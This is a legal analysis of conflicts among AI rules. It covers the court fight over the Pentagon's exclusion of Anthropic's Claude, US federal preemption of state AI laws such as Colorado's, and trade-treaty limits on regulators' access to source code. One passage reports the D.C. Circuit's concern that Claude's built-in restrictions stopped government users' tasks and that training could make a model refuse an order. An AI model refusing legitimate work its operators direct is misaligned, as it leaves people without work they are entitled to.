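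The government's main argument, as Hegseth puts it, is that a supplier that can limit what the armed forces do with a critical system has a veto over military decisions. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* adds that such a supplier creates an operational risk even if it never intends sabotage, and that decisions about war belong to officials who answer to the President and the public. The Department also denied wanting the two disputed uses; according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*, its spokesman said that mass surveillance is illegal and that the Department does not want weapons that operate without human involvement.

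Anthropic argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI allows forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. It accepted that the Department makes the military decisions and offered to help it change suppliers. At the hearing in May, Anthropic's lawyer said the government could decline to buy the model if it did not meet the government's needs, as Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reported.

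The California court ruled mostly for Anthropic on 27 August. The federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit ruled two to one for the Department on 25 September in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

| | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Section 3252, for national security systems | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
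| Source of the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Reason for the government's action | Retaliation for public criticism | Anthropic's refusal of a contract term |
| Result | The measures were unlawful | The exclusion was lawful |

The different statutes explain part of the disagreement, since an American supplier fits more easily under "any person" than under "an adversary". But the judges also viewed the facts differently. The D.C. Circuit emphasised that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, that these had stopped government users' tasks more than once, and that a dispute had arisen over Claude's use in a military operation. The California court found that the refusals at one health agency came from a commercial version of Claude. It also found that Anthropic could neither alter nor shut down a model the Department had deployed, and had told the Department that it did not object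 to the operation. These findings weaken the claim that Anthropic could interfere during a battle. They do not fully resolve the narrower worry that a model's training might make it refuse an order, although the Department tests each model before using it.

The D.C. Circuit's judgment leaves the Department's exclusion of Claude in force despite the ruling in California. By September, officials were planning to move all classified AI work to other suppliers by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the panel for using a dictionary to define key terms when Congress's own words pointed to other threats. Seventeen former officials supported the request and warned that the ruling would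 "threaten all defense contractors" (Vincent, 2026, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision*). The court had still not ruled on the request on 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought the court would probably agree to rehear the case.

### Contract terms or legal duties

This was a disagreement over contract terms. No law required Anthropic to prohibit the two uses or the Department to use Claude for them. Hegseth's January order required his officials to ask for a clause, but it could not oblige a company to accept it. There was not even a broad conflict of laws, because "lawful" here means only that no law forbids the use, and people often agree by contract not to do things that the law allows.

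The two positions were also closer in substance than the argument suggests. If Claude cannot reliably tell fighters from civilians, using it to attack people without supervision would probably violate the law of war, and an "any lawful use" clause would not permit it. But the clause would leave that judgement to the Department, whereas Anthropic had settled it in advance in its terms. The positions differed more on surveillance, because Anthropic wanted to prohibit some things that it thought the law might still allow.

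Military contractors came closer to facing conflicting duties. A contractor with a binding agreement to buy Claude for its civilian business would have had to break either that agreement or Hegseth's order to stop all dealings with Anthropic. The Northern District of California held that the order exceeded the statute. By then, the government had already retreated from the order. The law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* reports that the Justice Department told the court that contractors could keep using Claude for work unrelated to the Department of War.

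Hegseth had also threatened to use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what it needs for national defence. If he had used it successfully, Anthropic would have had a legal duty to provide Claude without its restrictions. That duty would have conflicted only with Anthropic's own policy. There would have been a strict conflict only if a second law had forbidden Anthropic to supply the model for those uses, and Congress has passed no such law.

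## When one law outranks another

Some laws take priority because of who made them or what they protect, even over newer and more specific laws. A single sentence in an act of Congress can override a long state AI statute passed a year later. Hierarchy is therefore the most decisive rule for resolving conflicts, but it works only where a legal system ranks its sources of law. The EU and the United States both rank the law of the union above the law of its member states. International law ranks its sources in only two cases.

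### The two higher ranks of international law

Treaties and custom generally have equal rank, and Koskenniemi's study group advised against borrowing a ranking from national law. One exception is jus cogens, which includes the prohibitions of torture, aggression, slavery and genocide. A treaty that conflicts with jus cogens is void. The other exception is Article 103 of the UN Charter, which gives a state's obligations under the Charter priority over its obligations under any other agreement. The other agreement stays valid, but the state may not apply the part that conflicts with the Charter.

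Article 103 matters mainly because it also covers binding decisions of the UN Security Council. After a bomb destroyed an airliner over the Scottish town of Lockerbie in 1988, Libya claimed the right under a 1971 aviation treaty to try the two suspects itself. The Security Council required Libya to hand them over. In 1992 the International Court of Justice declined to protect Libya's treaty rights while the case continued, because the Council's decision appeared to take priority. Similarly, if the Council banned the supply of military AI to some country, a state that kept supplying it could not use a trade agreement as a defence. The ban would bind companies once their governments had put it into national law.

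### Primacy in the EU

The EU's Court of Justice held in *Costa v ENEL* (1964) that EU law takes priority over national law, including later national statutes. In *Simmenthal* (1978) it added that every national court must itself set aside a conflicting national rule, without waiting for the legislature to repeal it. This is why the GDPR overrode the Austrian rule on trade secrets in *Dun & Bradstreet*.

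Primacy also limits what member states can add to the AI Act. According to the Act's preamble, they may not restrict AI further unless the Act allows it. Article 2(11) allows laws that give workers better protection when employers use AI. Spain could therefore give warehouse staff extra rights against software that allocates their tasks, but it could not make the developer obtain a second safety certificate before selling the software.

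Some national courts accept the primacy of EU law only within limits. In 2020 Germany's Constitutional Court refused to follow a Court of Justice judgment on bond purchases by the European Central Bank because it thought the EU institutions had exceeded their powers.

### Preemption in the United States

The Supremacy Clause of the US Constitution makes the Constitution, federal statutes and treaties "the supreme Law of the Land". Federal statutes can preempt, or override, state law in three ways. In express preemption, Congress writes into the statute that states may not regulate something. In field preemption, federal regulation of a subject is so complete that it leaves no room for state regulation, as the Supreme Court held for the registration of foreigners in *Arizona v. United States* (2012). Conflict preemption applies when it is impossible to comply with both federal and state law,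 or when the state law is an obstacle to what Congress intended to achieve.

In the United States, the X-ray company would face express preemption, because a 1976 statute bars states from setting requirements for medical devices that differ from or add to the federal ones. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that the statute blocks most injury claims under state law over devices that have passed the Food and Drug Administration's full review. But in *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Court had allowed such claims over a device that reached the market because it was similar to an older one. Most AI devices reach the market by this easier route, so state law still matters to their makers.

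Congress has passed no comprehensive AI statute, so no federal law expressly preempts state AI laws in general or occupies the field of AI regulation. Opponents of these laws have to rely on the Constitution or on older federal statutes that Congress wrote for other purposes.

### The executive order of December 2025

President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), on 11 December 2025. It sets a policy of "minimally burdensome" national rules for AI and gives federal officials these tasks:

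| Who | Task | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Attorney General | Set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court | 30 days |
| Commerce Department | Publish a list of "onerous" state AI laws | 90 days |
| Commerce Department | Make states with such laws ineligible for part of a broadband fund, as far as federal law allows | 90 days |
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Explain when the federal ban on deception preempts state laws that require changes to "truthful outputs" | 90 days |
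| Federal Communications Commission (FCC) | Begin deciding whether to adopt a reporting standard that preempts conflicting state laws | 90 days after the Commerce Department's list |
| Two White House advisers | Draft a statute that preempts conflicting state laws | None |

The order does not itself displace any state law. The Supremacy Clause covers laws, and a president can bind others only with authority from the Constitution or Congress. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), President George W. Bush had told state courts to enforce a judgment of the International Court of Justice on the rights of Mexican prisoners. The Supreme Court held that his memorandum could not override Texas's rules on criminal appeals. In *Kansas v. Garcia* (2020), it added that the enforcement priorities of federal officials do not preempt state law. Trump's order reflects this limit in part, since it calls for legislation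 and directs agencies to act "consistent with applicable law".

Under the funding condition, a state that wanted the money might agree not to enforce its AI law, but the law would remain valid, and the state could refuse. Agencies may attach such a condition only if Congress has authorized them to.

The order would exempt some state laws from preemption, including those on child safety and on a state's own use of AI, but only in the draft statute. The exemptions do not restrict the task force, which can challenge any state AI law that the Attorney General considers unlawful.

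The Justice Department first intervened against a state AI law in April 2026, in Colorado, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). Constantin's *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* (2026) reports that in August the department also supported xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, against a Minnesota ban on "nudification" tools, which create realistic nude images of people. xAI argued that the ban violated freedom of speech. On 4 September the court declined to suspend the ban, mainly because xAI had waited nearly three months to sue and had not shown irreparable harm, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. xAI has appealed.

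The FCC has not produced a standard that displaces any state law. In late November, Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) described the main federal attempts so far as the order, a set of proposals to Congress and an FTC draft. Unlike an order, a binding FCC regulation could preempt state law, but only if Congress had given the FCC power over the subject. In *Mozilla v. FCC* (2019), a federal appeals court struck down the FCC's attempt to block all state net-neutrality laws because the agency had disclaimed its own authority to regulate broadband in that way. The FCC's authority over AI models is at least as doubtful, since Congress created it to regulate communications by wire and radio.

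### The Colorado case

Colorado's 2024 statute, SB 24-205, required developers and deployers to take reasonable care to prevent "algorithmic discrimination" by high-risk systems. It exempted the use of AI to increase diversity or redress past discrimination. xAI sued Colorado's attorney general, Philip Weiser, on 9 April 2026. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's court record for *xAI v. Weiser* lists six claims under the Constitution's guarantees of free speech, due process and equal protection and its Commerce Clause. None depends on a federal statute preempting Colorado's.

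The United States joined the case on 24 April. It argued that the statute violated equal protection because a company could avoid liability only by monitoring results by race and sex and adjusting its system to remove disparities. It wrote in its complaint that "demographic calibration becomes the standard for compliance".

This argument could apply well beyond Colorado. Title VII of the federal Civil Rights Act also makes employers liable for some practices that unintentionally disadvantage a racial group. If a state cannot impose such liability because it encourages attention to race, the federal rule may be open to the same objection, as Justice Scalia noted in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009).

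No judge has ruled on these claims. Weiser agreed not to enforce the statute for now, and the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado approved the arrangement on 27 April in its *Minute Order* (2026). The order also covers any law that replaced the statute in the same legislative session. xAI must ask for an injunction within 28 days of Colorado adopting its final rules under whichever law applies. Weiser may not start an investigation or a case over any violation that occurs up to 14 days after the court decides on the injunction.

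Colorado then replaced the law with SB 26-189, which LawFuel's *Colorado's AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado's AI Act* (2026) dates to 14 May. The new law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its duties mainly concern telling people about decisions, according to Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?* A company must inform people when it uses an automated system to make an important decision about them, such as whether to hire them or lend them money. If the decision goes against them, the company has 30 days to explain what role the system played. They can also ask for human review, which the company must provide where commercially reasonable. The privacy group EPIC complained that the legislature had removed "many important safety and testing requirements", Broadband Breakfast reports.

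Colorado published proposed rules on 11 August and scheduled a hearing for 26 October (Mills, 2026, *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*). As of 16 November, the docket still showed no request for an injunction, and the court's latest substantive ruling was the April order.

The new statute may therefore take effect without anyone being able to enforce it. Only the attorney general can enforce it, because it gives individuals no right to sue. If Colorado adopted final rules on 15 December, xAI could wait until 12 January to request an injunction, and the ban on enforcement would last until two weeks after the court decided that request. As worded, the order permanently protects every company from enforcement over what it does in that period. xAI will probably have to rewrite its complaint, since much of what it challenged is no longer in the law.

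### Whether preventing discrimination means deceiving users

The FTC has a different argument against such laws, based on Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices. On 1 July 2026, almost four months after the deadline in the order, it voted 2–0 to seek comments on a draft policy statement, which was still a proposal in late November. With the unstated steps filled in, the argument runs as follows:

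1. AI companies market their systems, openly or by implication, as giving the most reliable answer possible within technical and resource limits.
2. Users reasonably expect this, and it affects their decisions.
3. A state law against discriminatory outputs pushes a company to steer its system away from the most accurate answer.
4. A company that does this without telling users deceives them and breaks Section 5, even if it was trying to obey state law.
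5. Federal law outranks state law, so it displaces the state's duty as far as the two conflict.

The first step relies on quotations from the companies' own advertising, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC seeks comment on AI accuracy policy statement* (2026). The FTC concluded in its press release (2026) that a law like Colorado's is "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme".

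Even if all five steps are sound, there is no strict conflict. On the FTC's reading, Colorado requires a company to steer its outputs to prevent discrimination. Section 5 prohibits this steering only if the company does not clearly tell users about it, so a company that steers and discloses obeys both laws. In its summary of the *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (FTC, 2026), the FTC accepts that truthful statements about a model's aims may prevent deception. Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services* (2026) adds that the company would have to repeat the disclosure and make it conspicuous. Such notices might put customers off, but the company could still comply with both laws.

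A strict conflict would arise if a state prohibited the disclosure, or if no disclosure could correct users' expectations. Colorado's 2024 law instead required developers to publish a summary of how they managed the risk of discrimination.

The third step is also weak as a general claim. The National Consumer Law Center's *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws* disputes the idea that reducing bias makes a system less accurate. Suppose a hiring system trained on an employer's past decisions rejects 20 of every 100 capable white applicants but 40 of every 100 capable Black applicants. If the company corrects the system so that it rejects only 20 of every 100 in each group, it treats Black applicants more fairly and makes fewer mistakes. In other cases, reducing bias can lower accuracy. When an illness is more common in one group than another,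 for example, equalising the rates of false alarms can make a diagnostic system less accurate overall.

For chatbots, it is harder to define the accurate answer that a company might depart from. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation's *The Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026) points out that a language model is of little use until its developer has trained it further on how to respond. That training always involves choices, so there is no neutral version to restore. The three groups accept that accuracy has a clear meaning in medical diagnosis, but they think its meaning is less clear in judging job applications, one of the main uses that Colorado regulates. They also object that the FTC would violate the First Amendment by becoming an arbiter of truth.

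The FTC might do better to claim a broad conflict under the obstacle test, but Section 5 is meant to prevent deception, and a company that discloses its adjustments serves that purpose. The goal of minimal AI rules comes from the President's order, not from Congress. In Title VII, Congress itself required employers to avoid some unintentional discrimination.

Title VII also offers a better example of a possible strict conflict. It forbids employers to adjust job test scores on the basis of race. If a state required an employer to add points to Black applicants' scores, the employer could not obey both laws. Colorado's 2024 statute did not require such adjustments. An employer could instead drop a question that put Black applicants at an unfair disadvantage and score everyone the same way.

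Courts would also decide how much weight to give the FTC's opinion. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the Food and Drug Administration had claimed in the preface to a regulation that its approval of drug labels preempted state injury claims. The Supreme Court gave that claim no weight, partly because the agency had not invited comments on it. The FTC did invite comments, but the Court also said that agencies have no special authority to pronounce on preemption unless Congress gives it to them. EPIC makes a similar objection. A final statement could still influence companies, because the FTC could sue a company that followed a state law without telling its users.

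### One national rule or many state laws

The case for preemption rests mostly on the problems of having many different rules. The executive order cites the burden of 50 regulatory regimes, especially on start-ups, and competition with other countries. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* quotes two of Colorado's own leaders, Governor Jared Polis and Weiser, the defendant in xAI's case, as warning that a "state-by-state patchwork" poses significant challenges for a strong technology sector.

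The states reply that Congress has not acted. *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, says that state legislators introduced more AI bills in the first half of 2026 than in 2025, some sponsored by Republicans. Legislators had also moved from sweeping laws to narrower ones on chatbots, employers and catastrophic risk. Illinois's bill on audits of frontier developers passed almost unanimously. Critics in both parties said that blocking the states would be a gift to the largest AI companies, which face little other oversight.

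The patchwork argument is more persuasive for rules on building models than for rules on using them. A developer usually trains one model for the whole country, so a single state can in effect decide how it is built. An employer in Denver already must follow Colorado's employment law, and a rule on hiring software adds to it without affecting employers in Ohio. Even for developers, the states' incident-reporting duties differ but do not conflict. The order also alleges that some states regulate beyond their borders. But in *National Pork Producers v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court upheld California's ban on selling pork from closely confined pigs, although most of the farms affected were in other states. A state law's effects elsewhere are therefore not enough to invalidate it.

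### What Congress might do

Congress can settle the question because its statutes outrank state law. In 2025 House Republicans proposed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. A narrower, bipartisan House draft followed in June 2026. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* reports that it would have required large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks. In return, states could not have passed or enforced laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years. That would have affected California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act much more than Colorado's law, which is mainly about decisions that affect individuals. Leading members of both parties harshly criticised the draft.

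Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act in the House. According to Broadband Breakfast, it would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning risk transparency, outside audits or incident reporting. States could still apply general laws, regulate deployers and users, protect minors and set terms for their own purchases. The word "new" leaves room for dispute over whether existing laws such as SB 53 would survive.

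On 19 November Trahan published a revised plan for "floor preemption", under which federal law would displace weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in force. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would also leave stronger state laws in place. Democrats will have a majority in the House from January 2027, which improves this approach's prospects there. A bill would still need to pass the Senate and get either the President's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

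A federal minimum would guarantee some protection everywhere, but companies would still face different rules in different states. Someone would also have to decide which law is more protective. For example, federal law might give developers 72 hours to report any serious incident, while a state gives them 24 hours but covers only deaths. The state's deadline is shorter, but the federal law covers more incidents. If a court compared the laws as a whole, it might set aside the state's deadline. If it compared them duty by duty, developers would have to report deaths within 24 hours and other serious incidents within 72.

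### How SB 53 accepts compliance with federal rules

California's SB 53 allows AI developers to meet the state's incident-reporting duty by following a future federal rule, even if Congress does not preempt state law. The state's emergency-services office may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document for this purpose if its requirements for reporting critical safety incidents are at least substantially equivalent to California's and are meant to assess, detect or reduce catastrophic risk. A developer can then declare that it will follow the federal rule. As long as it complies, California treats it as having met the state's duty, even if it reports only to a federal agency. If it breaks the federal rule, it also violates SB 53.

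Suppose a federal agency issued guidance asking for reports within ten days, using the same definition of an incident as SB 53. The guidance could not preempt California's 15-day rule, because it would not be binding law. But California could accept it, and a developer could then file one report instead of two. This mechanism leaves California to judge whether the federal rule is strict enough. It does not cover SB 53's other duties, such as publishing a safety framework, and no federal statute yet requires equivalent incident reports. Within California, SB 53 overrides any city or county rules from 2025 onwards on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk.

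## When two treaties collide over access to source code

Most treaties have equal rank, so hierarchy rarely decides which of two conflicting treaties applies. Lawyers often apply the later one instead, a rule called lex posterior. This works well if both treaties have the same members, but it fails when a state has made incompatible promises to different partners. AI regulation could lead to such conflicts over source code, the instructions that programmers write. Many governments have promised trading partners not to demand the source code of their companies' software, but regulators may need it to check an AI system.

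### Three states and two treaties

Article 30 of the Vienna Convention governs successive treaties on the same subject. If every party to the earlier treaty has also joined the later one, the earlier treaty applies only as far as it is compatible with the later one. None of the original parties can object, because they all agreed to the change.

If the two treaties have different members, Article 30 applies separately to each pair of states. Suppose that in 2020 states A, B and C agree never to demand source code from each other's companies. In 2027 A and B, but not C, sign a second treaty that requires them to inspect the source code of all medical AI on their markets, wherever it comes from.

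| Pair | Treaty that applies | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 2027 | Each must inspect all medical AI on its market |
| A and C | 2020 | Neither may demand code from the other's companies |
| B and C | 2020 | Neither may demand code from the other's companies |

When a company from C starts selling X-ray software in A, A's treaty with B requires it to inspect the source code, but its treaty with C forbids the inspection. This is a strict conflict because A cannot comply with both treaties. Article 30 has no rule for choosing between them, and Koskenniemi's study group concluded that no general rule could settle the matter. A has to choose which treaty to breach and is then responsible to the other party to that treaty.

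Nicaragua was in this position in 1914, when it granted the United States the right to build a canal even though an 1858 treaty obliged it to consult Costa Rica first. The Central American Court of Justice held in 1916 that Nicaragua had violated Costa Rica's rights, but the court would not declare the canal treaty void because the United States was outside its jurisdiction.

A and B could have avoided the problem by inspecting only each other's software. Article 41 of the Vienna Convention lets some parties to a treaty change it among themselves if the treaty does not forbid this, the other parties keep their rights, and the change does not defeat the treaty's purpose.

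### Agreeing on priority in advance

States can also settle priority when they write a treaty. Under Article 30(2), if a treaty includes a provision making it subject to another treaty, known as a savings clause, the other treaty prevails. The EU's digital trade agreement with Singapore, which contains a savings clause, took effect on 1 February 2026 (European Commission, *EU–Singapore Digital Trade Agreement enters into force*, 2026). *Agreement on digital trade* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) provides that nothing in it requires either side to act inconsistently with its WTO obligations. It also lists six provisions of the two sides' 2019 trade agreement that it replaces, so nobody has to work out which of them are incompatible with the new agreement.

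Other clauses are less clear about which treaty prevails. The United Kingdom and Singapore signed a digital agreement in 2022. In December 2024 the United Kingdom joined the Trans-Pacific trade agreement known as the CPTPP, which Singapore and ten other countries had signed in 2018. The two agreements differ on source code, and either could count as the later one. The CPTPP confirms its members' existing agreements with each other, but if a member thinks two provisions are inconsistent, that clause provides only for consultation.

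Article 27(2) of the Council of Europe's AI convention (2024) requires parties that are EU members to apply EU rules in their relations with each other on matters the convention covers. Lawyers call this a disconnection clause. EU members must still respect the convention's object and purpose and apply it in full towards other parties. France and Germany would therefore rely on the AI Act between themselves, while a party outside the EU could hold either of them to the convention.

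The EU ratified the convention in 2026 at a meeting in Chișinău, as CADE's *European Union ratifies Council of Europe AI convention* reports. Under the proposed Council decision, which EU Monitor reproduces, the EU will implement the convention "exclusively" through the AI Act and other EU law. This helps companies, which have only one set of rules to follow. But if the EU later weakened the AI Act below the convention's standard, it could not use the clause as a defence against a complaint from outside the EU.

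### What governments have promised about source code

The convention requires oversight bodies to have the "necessary powers", but it does not require anyone to inspect source code. A court could use systemic integration to read "necessary powers" together with a trade agreement. A conflict is more likely between a trade agreement and a statute such as the AI Act.

The AI Act of 2024 did not override the trade agreement the EU had made with the United Kingdom four years earlier, despite the principle that a later law prevails over an earlier one (lex posterior). Under Article 27 of the Vienna Convention, a state cannot use its own law to justify breaching a treaty. In EU law, too, the agreements the EU concludes rank above its regulations.

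According to *Algorithms Off-limits* (Irion, 2022), binding promises on source code first appeared in trade agreements in 2018. The basic promise is much the same in each agreement, but the exceptions differ considerably. The table covers the CPTPP, the agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada (USMCA), and two EU agreements. The text of the EU–UK clause is in *Digital Trade Rulez*, from the trade-policy newsletter Most Favoured Nation.

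| Agreement | What it protects | Exceptions for checks before sale | Exceptions for investigating a single case |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPTPP | Mass-market software, except in critical infrastructure | None specific to source code | A government may order changes to the code, but the clause gives it no right to see the code |
| USMCA | Source code and the algorithms expressed in it | None specific to routine checks | Regulators and courts, for a specific investigation or proceeding |
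| EU–UK | Source code | The agreement's general exceptions, which can cover certification | Courts, competition authorities, and regulators protecting the safety of "users online" |
| EU–Singapore | Source code | Regulators and conformity assessment bodies | Regulators, law enforcement and courts |

None of the agreements Irion compared defines source code. *AI Governance and the Future of Digital Trade Policy* (Jones, Collins and colleagues, 2024) warns that the term might reasonably also cover training data. *The EU-Singapore Digital Trade Agreement* (Ruiz Diaz, 2025), a study commissioned by a left-wing member of the European Parliament, goes further and includes the model's parameters, the numbers that training produces. That seems too broad, because a computing definition Irion cites, "a program in a source language", fits the program that trains a model but not the resulting numbers.

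Irion and Jones and colleagues also worry about application programming interfaces (APIs), which let outsiders send inputs to a system and receive its outputs. Programmers write APIs in source code too, so a broad reading of the ban might obstruct even tests that don't require looking inside the system. However, an auditor can use an API without reading the code behind it, so a tribunal could allow access to the API without allowing access to that code.

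### Checks before sale and investigations afterwards

A regulator might want source code for a routine check before a product goes on sale, or to investigate a specific product that has caused concern. The AI Act allows access for both purposes, but only as a last resort.

Before a product such as the X-ray software is sold, a notified body can examine the trained model, including its parameters, if it gives reasons and all other reasonable means of checking have proved insufficient. Once the product is on sale, Article 74(13) lets a market surveillance authority, the national regulator for products already on the market, see a high-risk system's source code. The authority must need the code to judge whether the system complies, and must first have exhausted testing and the provider's documents or found them insufficient. The Commission can also request the source code of general-purpose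 models. *AI developers see how EU Commission could access their models* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that draft rules from March 2026 would let the Commission inspect these models' weights and hosting infrastructure as well.

Suppose a British company makes the X-ray software. If parameters are not source code, the notified body can examine the trained model without raising an issue under the EU–UK agreement. If they are source code, the EU would have to rely on the agreement's general exceptions, for instance by arguing that access is necessary to protect human health. The AI Act's conditions would help, because a regulator that has tried everything else can more easily show that it needs the code.

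If the software is already in use and has missed tumours in several hospitals, a market surveillance authority may want the source code. The exception for regulators in the EU–UK agreement covers only laws on the safety of "users online", which probably doesn't include a radiologist using the software in a hospital. The authority could ask a court to order disclosure, or the EU could again rely on the general exceptions. The agreement is surprisingly weak here, since investigating harm to patients is among the best reasons for reading the code.

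The USMCA has the opposite weakness. If the company were American and the software were failing in Canadian hospitals, a Canadian regulator could demand the code for its investigation. But Canada could not require every American maker of medical AI to hand over its code before sale, unless a general exception applied. Jones and colleagues note that critics faulted the USMCA for leaving no room for advance checks such as those in the AI Act. A law modelled on the AI Act would be a borderline case, because the assessment is routine but the request for code depends on problems with a particular product. A tribunal might treat that request as a specific examination, but it would have more difficulty doing so if the request came from a notified body, which is neither a regulator nor a court.

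The Singapore agreement resolves most of these problems. It lets regulators and conformity assessment bodies demand code "either prior to or following" sale, to enforce laws with legitimate public policy objectives. A footnote lists "safe and trustworthy artificial intelligence" among these objectives. Notified bodies, which are often private firms, may not qualify, because the agreement includes non-governmental bodies only if they exercise powers delegated by a government. A company might dispute whether a firm it pays for an assessment exercises such powers.

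A company could not make that argument in court under the agreement itself, because Article 42 gives rights only to the EU and Singapore. Singapore's government would have to bring a complaint on the company's behalf, and might have little reason to do so over one inspection.

### How trade officials changed the draft AI Act

The EU–UK clause influenced the AI Act before the Commission had proposed it. The news site Euractiv reported this in *How trade commitments narrowed EU rules to access AI’s source codes* (2023), using internal Commission documents that Kristina Irion, a law professor at the University of Amsterdam, had obtained through a freedom of information request.

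On 9 April 2021 the Commission's trade department sent a note to the digital policy department, which was drafting the Act. According to the passages that Most Favoured Nation quotes, the trade officials thanked their colleagues for having already changed the rules on technical documentation and asked for more changes. The draft gave notified bodies and market surveillance authorities "full" access to source code, and the trade officials wanted to delete "full" in both places. They also wanted notified bodies to have access only to assess whether a high-risk system complied, and everyone who saw the code to be bound to keep it confidential. The proposal that the Commission published later that month included all these changes.

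Jones and colleagues conclude that the EU had to scale back its ambitions to fit its trade agreements. That is fair, but the change was limited because authorities could still obtain code when they needed it to check compliance. The requirement to try other means first came later, during the legislative process, so a note from April 2021 cannot show that trade law was the reason.

The Commission avoided a conflict by changing the law before any dispute arose. This is cheaper than litigation and gives companies a clear rule. The drawback is that no tribunal tested the trade department's reading of the agreement. Full access might have been lawful under one of the exceptions, and the United Kingdom might never have complained.

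The public also had no chance to object at the time. When a campaign group asked in 2023 for documents on the AI Act from the Commission's trade department, the Commission withheld two in full and parts of two others. It argued that disclosure could weaken the EU's position in trade talks, including those at the WTO. The group replied that people should know whether the EU was putting trade negotiations ahead of its own lawmaking. The European Ombudsman's *Decision on the European Commission’s refusal to give full public access* records that the Commission released more in September 2024, after the Act's adoption.

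Industry has since tried to narrow the Act directly. DIGITALEUROPE (2025) asked the EU to remove the provisions on access to source code altogether.

### Protection from forced disclosure against room to regulate

The case for these clauses is that some governments use product approval to make foreign companies hand over technology. A company that discloses its code to enter a market may later find a local competitor using it. Even the consumer organisation BEUC, which criticises the Singapore clause, accepts in *Key points on EU Singapore Digital Trade Agreement* (2025) that such demands tend to lead to intellectual property theft. Domestic trade-secret law may not help a foreign company much if the government demanding the code also controls the courts.

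However, the clauses mostly bind governments that do not force disclosure of source code, and Jones and colleagues point out that the governments that do have not signed them. Irion makes a similar point about the EU, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, and explains that they put the clause in agreements with each other to set a model for later negotiations. This strategy is reasonable if the model eventually spreads to countries such as China. So far China has opposed the clause at the WTO, and the large Asia-Pacific agreement it joined in 2020 does not include one.

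Critics also doubt that the exceptions will work. *Digital Trade Agreements* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2025), a paper for the campaign network EDRi, cites a count in which only two of 48 attempts to use the WTO's general exceptions succeeded. This is a serious concern for the EU–UK agreement, where the EU might have to rely on similar exceptions. It matters less for the Singapore agreement, whose clause leaves regulators' access outside the ban. EDRi's *EU adopts Digital Trade Agreement with Singapore despite warnings* objects that the Singapore exceptions are still subject to trade-law tests of proportionality. But the agreement requires "proportionate and targeted" access only for measures to keep digital markets competitive. For regulators enforcing other laws, it requires a legitimate objective and safeguards against leaks.

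The critics are more persuasive about future laws. The Singapore exception covers public authorities and assessment bodies but not researchers, trade unions or campaign groups. This does not conflict with the AI Act, which gives none of those excluded groups a right to source code. But the European Parliament's *Opportunities and challenges presented by a comprehensive artificial intelligence strategy* (2026), a resolution adopted in May, calls for researchers and civil society to have access to AI systems' source code and algorithms. If the EU made such access a condition of selling AI, it could breach the Singapore agreement. In November 2025, the Parliament approved that agreement and rejected a motion to ask the Court of Justice whether it was compatible with EU law.

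Countries without an AI law may give up more than they realise. Tech Policy Press' *How India's New Free Trade Agreement With the EU Limits AI Governance* argues that India has accepted a broad ban on requiring access to source code, with narrow exceptions, while the EU keeps its powers under the AI Act. This is not quite right legally, because the ban binds the EU too, and the AI Act cannot excuse a breach. But the EU does have a practical advantage, because it wrote its inspection powers with these clauses in mind, whereas India would have to fit a future law into exceptions it has already agreed to.

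Jones and colleagues would prefer to drop the clauses and protect code through trade-secret rules. Failing that, they suggest defining source code narrowly, stating that APIs are not covered, and exempting AI regulation broadly. The Singapore agreement already has a similarly broad exemption for data protection, which lets each side adopt the measures "it deems appropriate" as long as its law provides general ways to transfer data abroad. Such an exemption for AI would remove most of the conflict, but a government that wanted a company's technology could then describe its demand as AI regulation.

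### The WTO agreement and the American position

The WTO talks on electronic commerce could have spread the ban much more widely. Irion counted 86 members taking part in 2022, with the EU and the United States among those supporting a source-code clause. In October 2023 the United States withdrew its support, saying that many countries were reconsidering their rules on data and source code and needed room for that debate. In July 2024 the leaders of the talks published a text that contains no such clause, and the United States did not endorse it.

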